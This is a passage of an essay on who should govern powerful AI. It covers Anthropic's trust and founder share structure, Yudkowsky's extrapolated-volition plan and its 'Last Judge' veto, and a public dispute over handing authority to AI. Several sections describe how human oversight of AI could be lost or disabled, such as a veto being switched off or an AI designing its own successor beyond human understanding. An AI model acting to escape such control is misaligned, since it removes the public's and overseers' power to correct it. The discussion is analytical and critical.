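Anthropic says it trusts these seven because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It cites their collective background and a culture it calls "low-ego" and "truth-seeking". This is a claim about their ethical reliability as well as their skill, and it rests on the company's own account of the people who run it, whereas Plato required his candidates to pass tests set by others.

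The rules for leaving are more definite. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving "cause" for removal. The Class F share begins to expire once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. After that, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so outsiders would normally need at least two annual elections to replace a majority. The founders could stay in control for decades, since none of these rules sets a fixed term or lets the public dismiss them.

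### If the guardians disagree about delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would earn billions of dollars. The trustees want another six months of safety tests, while four of the seven founders and most public investors want to release it now.

The trustees can advise management and the board to wait, but the advice isn't binding. Before the listing, the company also had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would have given the trustees time to object. To force a delay, the trustees need the four directors they elect, who can win a board vote by four to three if all four seats are filled and all four directors agree. If one of them sides with management, the trustees can remove that director and elect a replacement, but the model may be on sale before the new director arrives.

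If the chief executive releases the model against the board's instructions, the same four directors could vote to dismiss him, but the dismissal might not last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

The founders cannot remove the trust's directors with the Class F share alone, because that share has no vote on those seats. They can re-elect the other three directors and win ordinary shareholder votes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the AI blogger thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which carry votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock employees have pledged to charity. If so, the trustees' power to delay the model would depend on whether enough employees agreed with them.

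Public investors have the least formal power. Even if every Class A shareholder outside the company voted for release, they could not outvote the founders, and they have no vote on the trust's directors. Some could sue the directors for failing to balance the required interests, which Delaware law allows if the shareholders suing a listed public benefit corporation together own at least 2% of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts are unlikely to overturn an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest, so a court would probably uphold a six-month delay for safety tests.

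Investors can also sell their shares, which could matter more than their votes. A falling share price makes it harder to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock, and employees may be the group that decides whether to overrule the trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure.

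The company's spending commitments add to this pressure. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its listing then raised about $79 billion more. It could therefore afford to delay one model for six months. A halt of several years would be much harder, because the company has committed to spend several times what it has and needs new sales to cover the difference.

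If the founders want to wait instead, management can hold the model back, and public investors cannot replace the managers. The arrangement protects a cautious founder very well against impatient shareholders, but it gives the trust much weaker protection against impatient founders, especially if the staff agree with them.

### The company's case for the arrangement

Anthropic argues that ordinary shareholders would push it to put money ahead of safety. It tells investors that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares, in both the short and long term. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company also says the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover harder. Otherwise, a buyer with enough money could acquire the company and drop its safety commitments.

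Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at cyberattacks, and has chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it can use its computing power for research and safety. These decisions show that its managers sometimes give up sales. They are weaker evidence of the trust's influence, because Anthropic does not claim that the trustees forced either decision, and a company short of computing power might skip image generators for purely commercial reasons.

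Another argument for this arrangement is that several people share power. Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, contrasts the seven founders with SpaceX, where control is concentrated in Elon Musk. Several people can catch one another's mistakes, but only if they judge independently. If each of seven people had an independent 80% chance of judging a release correctly, a majority would be right about 97% of the time. If all seven always thought alike, they would be right only 80% of the time, no better than one person. Anthropic's founders are somewhere in between. They left OpenAI as a group in 2020 and have stayed together since, some met more than a decade ago, and two are siblings.

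The founders' incentives also differ from the trustees'. Each founder kept about 240 million shares after the listing, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their Anthropic stock to charity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge makes personal greed a less likely motive, but a founder who plans to give the money away may still want more to give. The pledge also doesn't address a wish to win, or the belief that the world is safer if one's own company is ahead.

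That belief matters because a company insulated from its shareholders still faces competitors. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Nielsen similarly argued that companies run by well-meaning chief executives still have to keep up with whoever grows fastest. Guardians who cannot be outvoted can choose to let their company fall behind, but they then control a less important part of the technology.

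Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body devoted to the company's mission that sits above a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that concludes that Anthropic's structure is better, but that neither company has solved the conflict between mission and money.

### Who chooses, checks and can overrule the trustees

The trustees choose their own successors, as the members of Szilard's Bund would have done. This keeps investors from filling the trust with people who want higher profits, but trustees who share a blind spot may keep choosing successors who have it too. One-year terms help only if the trustees are willing to vote a colleague out, because nobody else elects trustees.

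The five present trustees come from law, economics, physics, global health and national security, and most are new, so they do not look like a closed circle of friends. But thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group on the most advanced AI models, is a partial exception. None of the trustees is known mainly for technical research on AI safety, though AI safety comes first in the filing's list of expertise the trust is meant to have. They may therefore depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

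The trust consults the company about new trustees, which adds to this dependence. Anthropic can reasonably say that it knows what the work involves and that being consulted is different from having a veto. But a company that is consulted every time can steer the trust away from awkward candidates without formally rejecting any. Outsiders would find it difficult to judge whether this happens, because successful steering would leave little public trace.

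The listing created a similar problem on the board. Because the trust elects a majority of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The trust's power to elect directors, which is meant to check management, has therefore exempted management from one of the usual checks. However, the trust chose both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell.

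The power to amend or end the trust matters even more than the choice of trustees. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In October, loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that the power must be in the trust agreement. The charter required the trust's own consent to convert the Class T share into an ordinary one. The trust agreement was not public at the time, and neither was a separate voting agreement that, as loops pointed out, might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

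A provision for ending the trust guards against trustees who become corrupt or foolish. If nobody could remove them, the company would have the same problem as Plato's city. But the founders, employees and investors hold the power to end the trust, and they are the people it is supposed to check. Enforcement has the same problem. According to public descriptions from before the listing, the company could enforce the agreement, as could stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, but a member of the public who thought the trustees were neglecting humanity could not.

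Delaware law requires Anthropic's directors to take account of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but those people cannot sue if the directors ignore them, because only shareholders can bring that kind of claim. Public officials have a little more of a role at OpenAI, which reached an agreement about its structure with state attorneys general in October 2025. Anthropic's defenders can reply that no company lets the public elect its board, and that governments can still regulate Anthropic. This is a good reply if governments are able and willing to regulate, but it is less reassuring if the trust is meant to make up for their failure to do so.

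### Amodei and democratic control

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This will comfort people who fear a reckless government, but voters and their representatives also use political pressure to get powerful companies to change course. Amodei did not say how he would tell their pressure from a reckless government's.

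In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, he said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. Asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he answered that no one had, and he gave this as a reason for regulating the technology. He does not claim that founders have a right to rule, but he thinks they should act responsibly while governments catch up.

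In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to lift restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Critics said an unelected executive was overruling an elected government on national defence. His supporters replied that a supplier may decline to sell something, and that a demand from one department is not a law passed by Congress.

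The supporters have the stronger argument as long as the government can buy a similar model elsewhere, because Amodei then decides only what his own company will take part in, whereas a guardian decides for everyone. The difference shrinks if one company's models are far ahead of the rest. Its refusal may then determine what the government can do, and its consent could give a government surveillance powers that the public never voted for.

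Amodei's promise also seems stronger than the company's filing. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will not slow the pace of frontier development on its own and wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry. The two positions are compatible if pacing means delaying a particular unsafe model while continuing frontier development. They conflict if making AI safe requires Anthropic to stop while its rivals continue. In that case, only the trustees, the founders and perhaps the employees would have a vote.

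## Choosing whose values a superintelligence would follow

Anthropic's trustees and founders face a new decision each time the company trains a model. In another version of the proposal, the chosen few would be needed only once, to supply the values that a superintelligence acts on. The AI would decide everything after that. Nobody would have to stay honest through years in office, but a bad choice might be impossible to correct.

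In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the best-known plan for choosing such an AI's values, which he wanted to keep out of the hands of any small group. He proposed that the first superintelligence should estimate what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. He thought that getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal reliably would be harder than choosing the goal. He warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. His plan is useful only if engineers solve that problem first.

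### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is inside. Unlike his decision, Fred's "volition" is box B, which he would choose if he knew the diamond was there. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would choose if they were wiser and better informed.

For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky describes this as what we would want if we knew more, could think faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. The first condition would correct mistakes like Fred's, and the third would correct bad motives. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but the AI finds that his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. The AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because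 a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. It would also model how people would change one another's minds, since nobody forms their values alone.

The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The strength of a wish would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% might block a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky came to doubt that programmers should fix these rules at the start, because people required to compromise on everything can hardly ever abolish that requirement. If people's wishes proved too contradictory or too hard to predict, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing.

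Yudkowsky had some hope that people would agree. He argued that hatreds between peoples cancel out because they point in opposite directions, whereas Gandhi's love for everyone adds to other people's goodwill. This may work for two enemies of similar size, but a small minority has much less hatred to cancel that of a large majority that despises it. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to shut out the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he listed ten. He guessed that a better one would come from humanity's extrapolated will.

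### Why he included everyone, and who might check the result

Yudkowsky called the AI's programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over its starting values. To find a fair rule, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted not to ruin the future. Neither side would adopt the other's values, but both could accept the advice to include everybody, because each would want the other to follow it.

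This argument gives a group good reason to bargain only if the group thinks its values may be wrong or that somebody else may build the AI first.

Someone also has to decide who counts as "everyone". Yudkowsky would start with the people alive at the time, about six billion when he wrote. Chimpanzees would get a say only if the extrapolated wishes of those people favoured it. He considered starting with a separate extrapolated wish for each person, but rejected the idea. He argued that a collective process could later decide to leave individuals to themselves, but separate individuals could not rewrite the rules between them if the programmers had got those rules wrong.

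Even a good future might horrify people today. The United States of 2000 would have shocked Americans of 1800, and Yudkowsky thinks most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. This makes it unclear whether anyone should inspect the outcome before the AI acts. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome.

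He limited the judge to one answer because he wanted the builders to be able to stop the AI but not to steer it towards results they liked. If the first design failed, they could try up to about three in all. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and would be much more like picking the future they preferred.

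The judge is a guardian with a single veto. Yudkowsky would let the programmers appoint this person but gives no test for broad-mindedness.

The essay *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes several ways such a veto could fail. The switch might be faulty, or reckless builders might remove it because they think their goal is obviously right. Careful builders might also disable it if it kept stopping the AI and they suspected a fault while a rival was about to launch something worse.

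The essay mostly discusses a version that gives the veto to an extrapolated judge, a wiser Steve, instead of Steve himself. If the extrapolation rests on a mistake about what a human mind is, it may produce a mind that knows it isn't Steve and feels it has no right to block a human project. The real Steve would not notice the problem, and the AI would have no reason to treat it as one. The essay compares the veto to a seat belt, which helps a sensible driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

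### Starting from Nobel laureates instead

A contributor to the forum LessWrong proposed keeping Yudkowsky's method but applying it first to a small, distinguished group. The main example was winners of Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize. The AI would extrapolate the group's wishes, but the group would not govern anybody. The AI might later decide to include everyone.

Part of the case for using a small group is practical. Scanning more than seven billion brains might be impossibly expensive, and many people would refuse. If the AI then shut itself down because people's wishes did not agree, its builders would have disrupted the whole world for nothing and given careless rivals time to catch up. The values of a small, like-minded group would conflict less, so the programmers would find it easier to get a clear result.

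Choosing people by lottery would solve most of the practical problem. If 20% of humanity held a view, about 17.5% to 22.5% of people in a random sample of 1,000 would hold it, in 19 samples out of 20. The cost of scanning is therefore a reason to use fewer people, but not to use distinguished ones. A random sample would preserve humanity's disagreements, which would make the programming harder. But agreement within a hand-picked group may only mean that the choosers left out the people who would have objected.

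A stronger argument for the proposal is about cruelty. If most of humanity might turn out to be selfish, starting with everyone's values risks everyone's future. The proposer thought that devoting one's life to science took unusual character, which would make laureates more likely to end up kind. They might also have higher standards and be less willing to settle for a future of drugged bliss. Given the stakes, the proposer thought leaving most people out of the first step was a very small wrong.

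Critics replied that scientific achievement is weak evidence of character. The physics laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark supported Hitler and campaigned against "Jewish physics". Their cases show that the prize does not screen for kindness, though two men among hundreds of laureates do not show that scientists are worse than other people. The laureates' intelligence is also a poor reason to pick them, because the AI would already estimate what people would want if they were smarter.

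Laureates are also similar to one another. Most are men who built successful careers in a few rich countries, so they may share faults that extrapolating their values together would not cancel out. The proposer acknowledged that a small group might come under the influence of one person or ideology.

The hardest objection to answer is that every faction would claim the same right to choose. The proposer would not want al-Qaeda to pick the group, and judged al-Qaeda's candidates worse than humanity as a whole and Nobel laureates better. That may well be correct, but other factions would say the same about their own candidates, and a judgment they reject could not persuade them otherwise. Yudkowsky had already written that programmers who put their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into an AI's search for leaders would be "taking over the world by proxy". He added that if our best people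 are not good enough as they are, we would have to extrapolate them too, so we might as well extrapolate everyone.

### Whether extrapolation makes the choice harmless

One defence of starting with laureates is that it makes no difference whose values the AI starts from, because a herder and a physicist might reach the same conclusions given enough knowledge and time to think. Anyone who wants laureates for their better values cannot use this defence. If everyone would reach the same conclusions, starting with laureates harms nobody but doesn't produce better values. If they would reach different conclusions, starting with laureates might produce better values, but the people who chose them would have decided what kind of world everyone else lives in.

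The proposer's best answer is that the first extrapolation of people's values will be crude. A perfect procedure might lead everyone to the same values, but a crude one would leave people closer to the values they started with, so it is safer to start with people whose values are already close to those a perfect procedure would reach. But to pick those people, the choosers would need to know what values humanity would reach on reflection, which is what they are building the AI to find out.

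There is also little reason to expect a single result. Better information would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes, but it might not settle Dahl's choice between two nuclear strategies, because people can agree on the odds and still disagree about which losses are worse. Yudkowsky accepts that different satisfactory starting procedures might lead to different stable results, and he doesn't mind as long as each is a good place to live.

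The essay on the last judge, by contrast, argues that no way of extrapolating a person is objectively correct, and that changing one detail could change the outcome completely. For example, if the delegates who represent a few people became slightly less willing to compromise, a different small group might end up in control. Extrapolation can make the choice of group matter less by removing plain errors, but it can also amplify small initial differences.

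### Whether builders can leave no personal mark

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, accepts that a few people may have to act for everyone. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, he thinks whoever is able to prevent a catastrophe will have to do it. In his view, these people must leave no personal mark on the future. They should end the immediate danger and then pass the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral growth. Soares thinks it would have been terrible for the Romans to fix their morals in place forever, and that it would be terrible for any modern society to do so. The danger is lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can reverse. He argues that it shouldn't matter who the builders are if they do the job properly.

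Soares expects people who can solve such a hard technical problem to recognise the moral danger of their position. He also says the serious researchers he knows of are already trying not to impose their views. But he is vouching for his own colleagues, and technical skill is not obviously a sign of restraint.

The main objection is that builders who try to keep their own values from shaping the future are still making a decision on everyone's behalf. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2004, writing, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." To end the immediate danger, the builders would presumably have to stop everyone else from making a dangerous AI, which would require power over governments and companies. They would also have to decide when the danger was over and which process should take over.

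Even keeping the future open favors some values over others. Someone who cares most about abolishing suffering would not want to leave later generations free to bring back torture. Soares's builders would still be far better than builders who made their own opinions permanent. But they would choose who decides next and by what rules, so it would matter who they were.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky ignored politics. He doubted that the builders of a small project would get to choose an AI's values, because he expected the US government to take over any such project that came close to true AI. As a precedent, he cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whom the government ordered to keep quiet after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Davida's case is weaker evidence than Hibbard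 suggests, because the government soon withdrew the order after protests. But the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 supports the general point that governments will intervene.

Hibbard also pointed out that if Yudkowsky's AI shut itself down because people's wishes did not agree, somebody else could build a less careful one. He thought disagreement was likely because an AI can only predict a range of possible futures, and a single volition may not fit them all.

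Hibbard preferred an AI that kept responding to people's happiness and unhappiness to one that worked out a "final" volition in advance. His complaint about finality is partly unfair, because Yudkowsky wanted his procedure to be able to replace itself and hoped that people would eventually mature enough to vote directly. Still, Hibbard's version has the advantage of counting people's real reactions, not only an AI's prediction of them. Someone would still have to choose the formula for adding up everyone's happiness.

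### The dispute over "handoverism"

In November 2026, leading AI companies began arguing publicly about "handoverism", a critical name for planning to let AI systems take charge. On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei believed humans will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. The report relied on unnamed sources, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had rejected giving AI control of society, and Sam Altman had called for people to keep authority over the future. Axios also reported on an Anthropic slide from several years earlier, revealed by a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

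Amodei called the claim absurd. He wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He would not give up self-determination even if rule by AI were more efficient. He distinguished governing people from tasks such as driving cars or designing drugs. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human agency while selling automation themselves, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI*.

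The evidence against Amodei is thin, since it consists of anonymous accounts and an old slide, and his rivals gain from repeating the charge. But his distinction between tasks and government is weakest in the case that matters most, when an AI designs its successor. That is a technical task, but if no human understands the result, people may lose the power to take later decisions back. This would be alienation of control in Dahl's sense, even if nobody agreed to hand over control. Amodei recognises this danger and says Anthropic does not expect Claude to be able to build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision.

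Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs would reflect on moral questions and change their values as a result. Yudkowsky also wanted room for moral growth, but his AI would extrapolate how human minds would grow, while these AIs would do the reflecting themselves and might reach conclusions that no human would.

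An arrangement like this looks like guardianship with an AI as the guardian. The AI would have final control because of its values and judgment, and the people affected would not have elected it. The company that trained it would do the choosing, and would try to create good character rather than find someone who already had it. People who object to any ruler they cannot dismiss, however wise, would still object to a better-behaved AI.

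Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticizes those who choose the values. Anthropic and a nonprofit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution, which sets out the model's values, but the company decides whether and how to use such advice. In February, Amodei said representative governments might eventually have input into the constitution, but legislation was too slow for this now. He later told CBS he could imagine joint governance by democratic countries, which would take years to set up. Obsolete argues that a democratic process would have begun by asking whether to build the technology at all. Amodei's defenders can reply that few technologies began with a vote and that legislatures are free to ban this one.

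On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The company argued that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. This is also an objection to Yudkowsky's plan. He denied that people would be handing their destiny to an outside god, because the AI would act on their own wishes and change its rules if they screamed. But people would still have to rely on the AI to keep working as intended, since its builders would eventually give up the off switch.

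Altman wrote that society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Yet OpenAI's proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. The proposal doesn't say who would check compliance. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code.

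The same day, Amodei proposed a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day wait. If legislators passed it, Amodei's law would give public officials a veto that OpenAI's proposal lacks. Neither company proposed a vote on whether to build superintelligence.

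## The democratic case against guardians

Many of the doubts raised so far are that guardians might be foolish, biased or corrupt. Democratic theorists also have objections that would hold even if guardians were able and good. Both sides can start from the premise that everyone's life matters equally. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, calls this premise intrinsic equality and grants that guardians could accept it, as Plato's were meant to. Advocates of guardianship claim only that some people know much better than others how to serve everybody.

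### What guardians would have to know

Dahl's guardian needs moral understanding, virtue and technical knowledge, but experts can usually show only the last. In his lecture on nuclear weapons, Dahl argues that more training would not supply the other two. Mastering one field today means neglecting others, and no single science combines moral and technical judgment. He suggests testing anyone who thinks theirs does by having them state their policies in a dozen fields and asking specialists in each field to mark the answers. Experts also rely on hunches about how the world works that their science cannot confirm, and other people's hunches may be just as good.

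One of his examples is the American decision to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The Soviet Union did the same, which made arms control harder. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to smaller, single-warhead missiles. Many critics had used common sense to predict these problems.

A simplified calculation shows what worried them. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. Two warheads aimed at the same silo destroy it 96% of the time. With one warhead per missile, an attacker can fire everything at 500 silos and destroy about 480, leaving itself with no missiles and the victim with about 520. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos using only 200 missiles, leaving itself with 800 and the victim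 with about 40. Missiles with ten warheads therefore give each side a strong reason to fire first in a crisis, and to fear that the other will.

Engineers can work out odds like these. But the extra warheads could also overwhelm missile defences, and somebody had to decide how much additional risk of war that advantage was worth. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge both countries to stop deploying new strategic weapons. The first American missiles with several warheads went into service that June anyway.

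Advocates of guardians can answer that the Pentagon's planners were never true guardians, and that people with more moral understanding would have chosen better. Dahl anticipates this answer and doubts that moral understanding comes with the job, because specialists may find the moral questions so disturbing that they avoid them. Paul Bracken, who studied how the superpowers would command their nuclear forces, knew of no analysis of how to end a nuclear war in Europe. Dahl credits the Catholic bishops of the United States with making many citizens think about such questions through a 1983 letter. The bishops held that starting a nuclear war could never be right, but even they were less precise about how much risk of war a country may run to deter an enemy.

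A better answer is that guardians only need better judgment than voters, not perfect judgment. Dahl's evidence against this is weaker. He cites a review of forecasting studies in which experts did little or no better than laypeople. This counts against trusting experts, but it doesn't show that voters would do better. Dahl himself wrote in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016). He thought such problems were becoming more common and that traditional theories of democracy had no rational answer to them.

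Dahl's later case therefore puts the burden of proof on the guardians. We normally let adults judge their own interests, and a court has to examine the evidence before it puts an adult under a guardian. Dahl thinks a group asking for complete and final authority over everyone should have to meet at least as high a standard, and that no group has. In *Democracy and its critics*, Dahl (1989) gives the case for guardianship its own chapter before he answers it, so he did not think it was easy to dismiss.

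### Keeping the power to take decisions back

People who favour guardians often compare them to doctors and pilots, whom we trust with our lives. Dahl replies that experts should advise people and leave the final decision to them. A government can also imprison people who disobey it, whereas a doctor's advice to one patient binds nobody else.

Good rulers can also neglect people without meaning to. In 1861, when most working men in Britain could not vote, John Stuart Mill complained that members of Parliament never looked at a question through a working man's eyes. He did not accuse them of deliberately sacrificing workers to their own interests. Guardians could reduce this problem by consulting widely, and conscientious ones would. But the people they consulted would have no way to make them act on what they heard.

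Dahl also thinks that authoritarian rulers at their worst do much more harm than a bad democracy. Democracy at its best, he argues, gives everyone the freedom to take part in making the laws, while even ideal guardians would keep that freedom to themselves. He adds that citizens who make their own mistakes can learn from them and become more responsible.

Dahl's argument about learning is weakest for the technologies that lead people to propose guardians, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. But guardians can make such a mistake too, and a public that cannot dismiss them has no way to stop it. Dahl thought leaders of undemocratic countries had made the worst blunders of the twentieth century. The danger of an irreversible mistake is a good reason to make some decisions slowly, or to require several people to agree, but it does not by itself favour a group that nobody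 can overrule.

### "What makes you boss?"

Dahl's case would be weaker if somebody clearly did know better than everyone else. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what governments should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best gave people a right to rule, whether Catholics had that right would depend only on whether Catholicism is true, and Catholics powerful enough to take over could answer that question themselves.

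In private life, it is easy to see that knowing what is best for someone does not give a person the right to decide for them. A contributor to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians has a sister-in-law who is a dietitian. She knows better than the contributor what the contributor should eat, but that gives her no right to choose the contributor's dinner.

Estlund thinks expertise can justify political authority only if people with a wide range of outlooks could accept the claim to expertise. He excludes crazy and vicious outlooks but includes many mistaken ones. He would ignore someone who objects that the government hasn't made him king, or that it gives too much power to the fairies. But someone who doubts that the pope has superior moral knowledge has a reasonable objection, even if the pope has it.

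Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is the hardest to reject on this view. It is a mild form of epistocracy, which means giving those who know more either sole rule or more votes. Everyone would have at least one vote, and hardly anyone denies that education helps people govern well. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund grants all of this but objects that educated people may share some other trait that cancels the benefit of their education. In many countries, for example, they have been disproportionately white, rich or male.

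Mill's supporters could correct for this by giving extra votes only to a sample of educated people that matches the population by race, class and sex, and by religion too if someone objects to the mix. But a critic might suspect that the educated are more often racist in ways that no practical test would reveal, or that they share a fault nobody has thought of. Estlund imagines, for example, that highly educated people turn out to be sexually frustrated and so pass puritanical laws. The critic doesn't have to prove any of this, as long as a reasonable person could suspect it given how privileged rulers have behaved in the past.

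This objection applies much more strongly to guardians than to Mill's voters. Five trustees, seven founders or a few hundred Nobel laureates cannot represent the population even roughly, and they are usually chosen for their judgment, which is harder to verify than a degree.

Caplan replied that majorities also boss people around. Estlund agrees, and in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) he says that his question is a real one that may have a satisfactory answer in some cases. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan goes further, arguing that Estlund's objections would rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. Reasonable people can also dispute majority rule, and Estlund acknowledges in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most of them never consented to the government they live under.

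Majority rule has one advantage over guardianship, which is that a citizen who loses a vote doesn't have to accept that the winners are wiser, whereas a guardian's right to decide depends entirely on being wiser or better. But Mulligan has found a real weakness in Estlund's argument, because Estlund never says exactly which objections are reasonable. No government would pass his test if almost any doubt counted, though some guardians might if only strong doubts did.

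Estlund's argument is also narrower than it first appears. He doesn't claim that everyone must have equal power, and he accepts that legislators have more than ordinary voters. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of his view, argues that he fails to rule out every form of epistocracy. Even if every list of wise people is rejected, somebody still has to hold a dangerous technology that already exists. Rejecting the lists does favour holders whose authority comes from an office and whom voters can replace.

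### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that people under the guardians' power are unfree even if the guardians always use it well. He takes the idea from Rome, where a slave with an indulgent master might do as he liked, but only because the master allowed it. In an interview in Prospect's *Just freedom*, he says you cannot be free under another person's power even if that person is "really nice to you".

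In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that people interfere in your choice if they remove an option, replace it, deceive you about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate you if they can interfere more or less at will, whether or not they ever do. An employer who could fire you for criticising the government dominates you in that choice, even if she lets everyone speak freely at election time.

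People can be dominated without knowing it. If somebody dominated you, you were less free than you thought, even if you only find out years later. In Szilard's story, scientists may have been ruling through the dolphins. If they were, they dominated the public, even though the public was grateful and had never heard of them.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more basic wrong is subordination, or ranking below somebody else. On Pettit's reading of him, subordination requires that people notice the difference in power, and only an individual can subordinate another individual. Hidden guardians might then subordinate nobody. A board acting as a body would not subordinate anyone, though its individual members still might. Kolodny's account explains why a famous founder with great power can be more galling than an anonymous committee, but Pettit's is more useful for judging guardians, since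 secrecy and committees can make unchecked power harder to challenge.

Some critics say that people lose freedom only when interference happens or is likely, so they would see little loss under reliably kind guardians. Pettit would answer that people are still subject to the guardians' will. The two sides disagree about what freedom is, so proof that the guardians are kind would not settle the dispute.

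A stronger reply is that dangerous technology creates domination. If one angry person could build a weapon that destroys a city, everyone nearby would live at that person's mercy. Guardians who took such weapons away might leave people freer overall. Pettit could accept this argument, since he wants the state to protect citizens from one another. But he also wants citizens to be safe from the state, so he would object to the guardians if nobody could control them.

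Pettit asks only that people be secure enough to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social pressure can sometimes provide that security, but it would be weak protection against a few people who hold an overwhelming weapon. Because any ruler, including a majority, can dominate a minority, Pettit argues that citizens must share control over government equally. Existing democracies meet this demanding requirement only in part.

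### The right to competent rule

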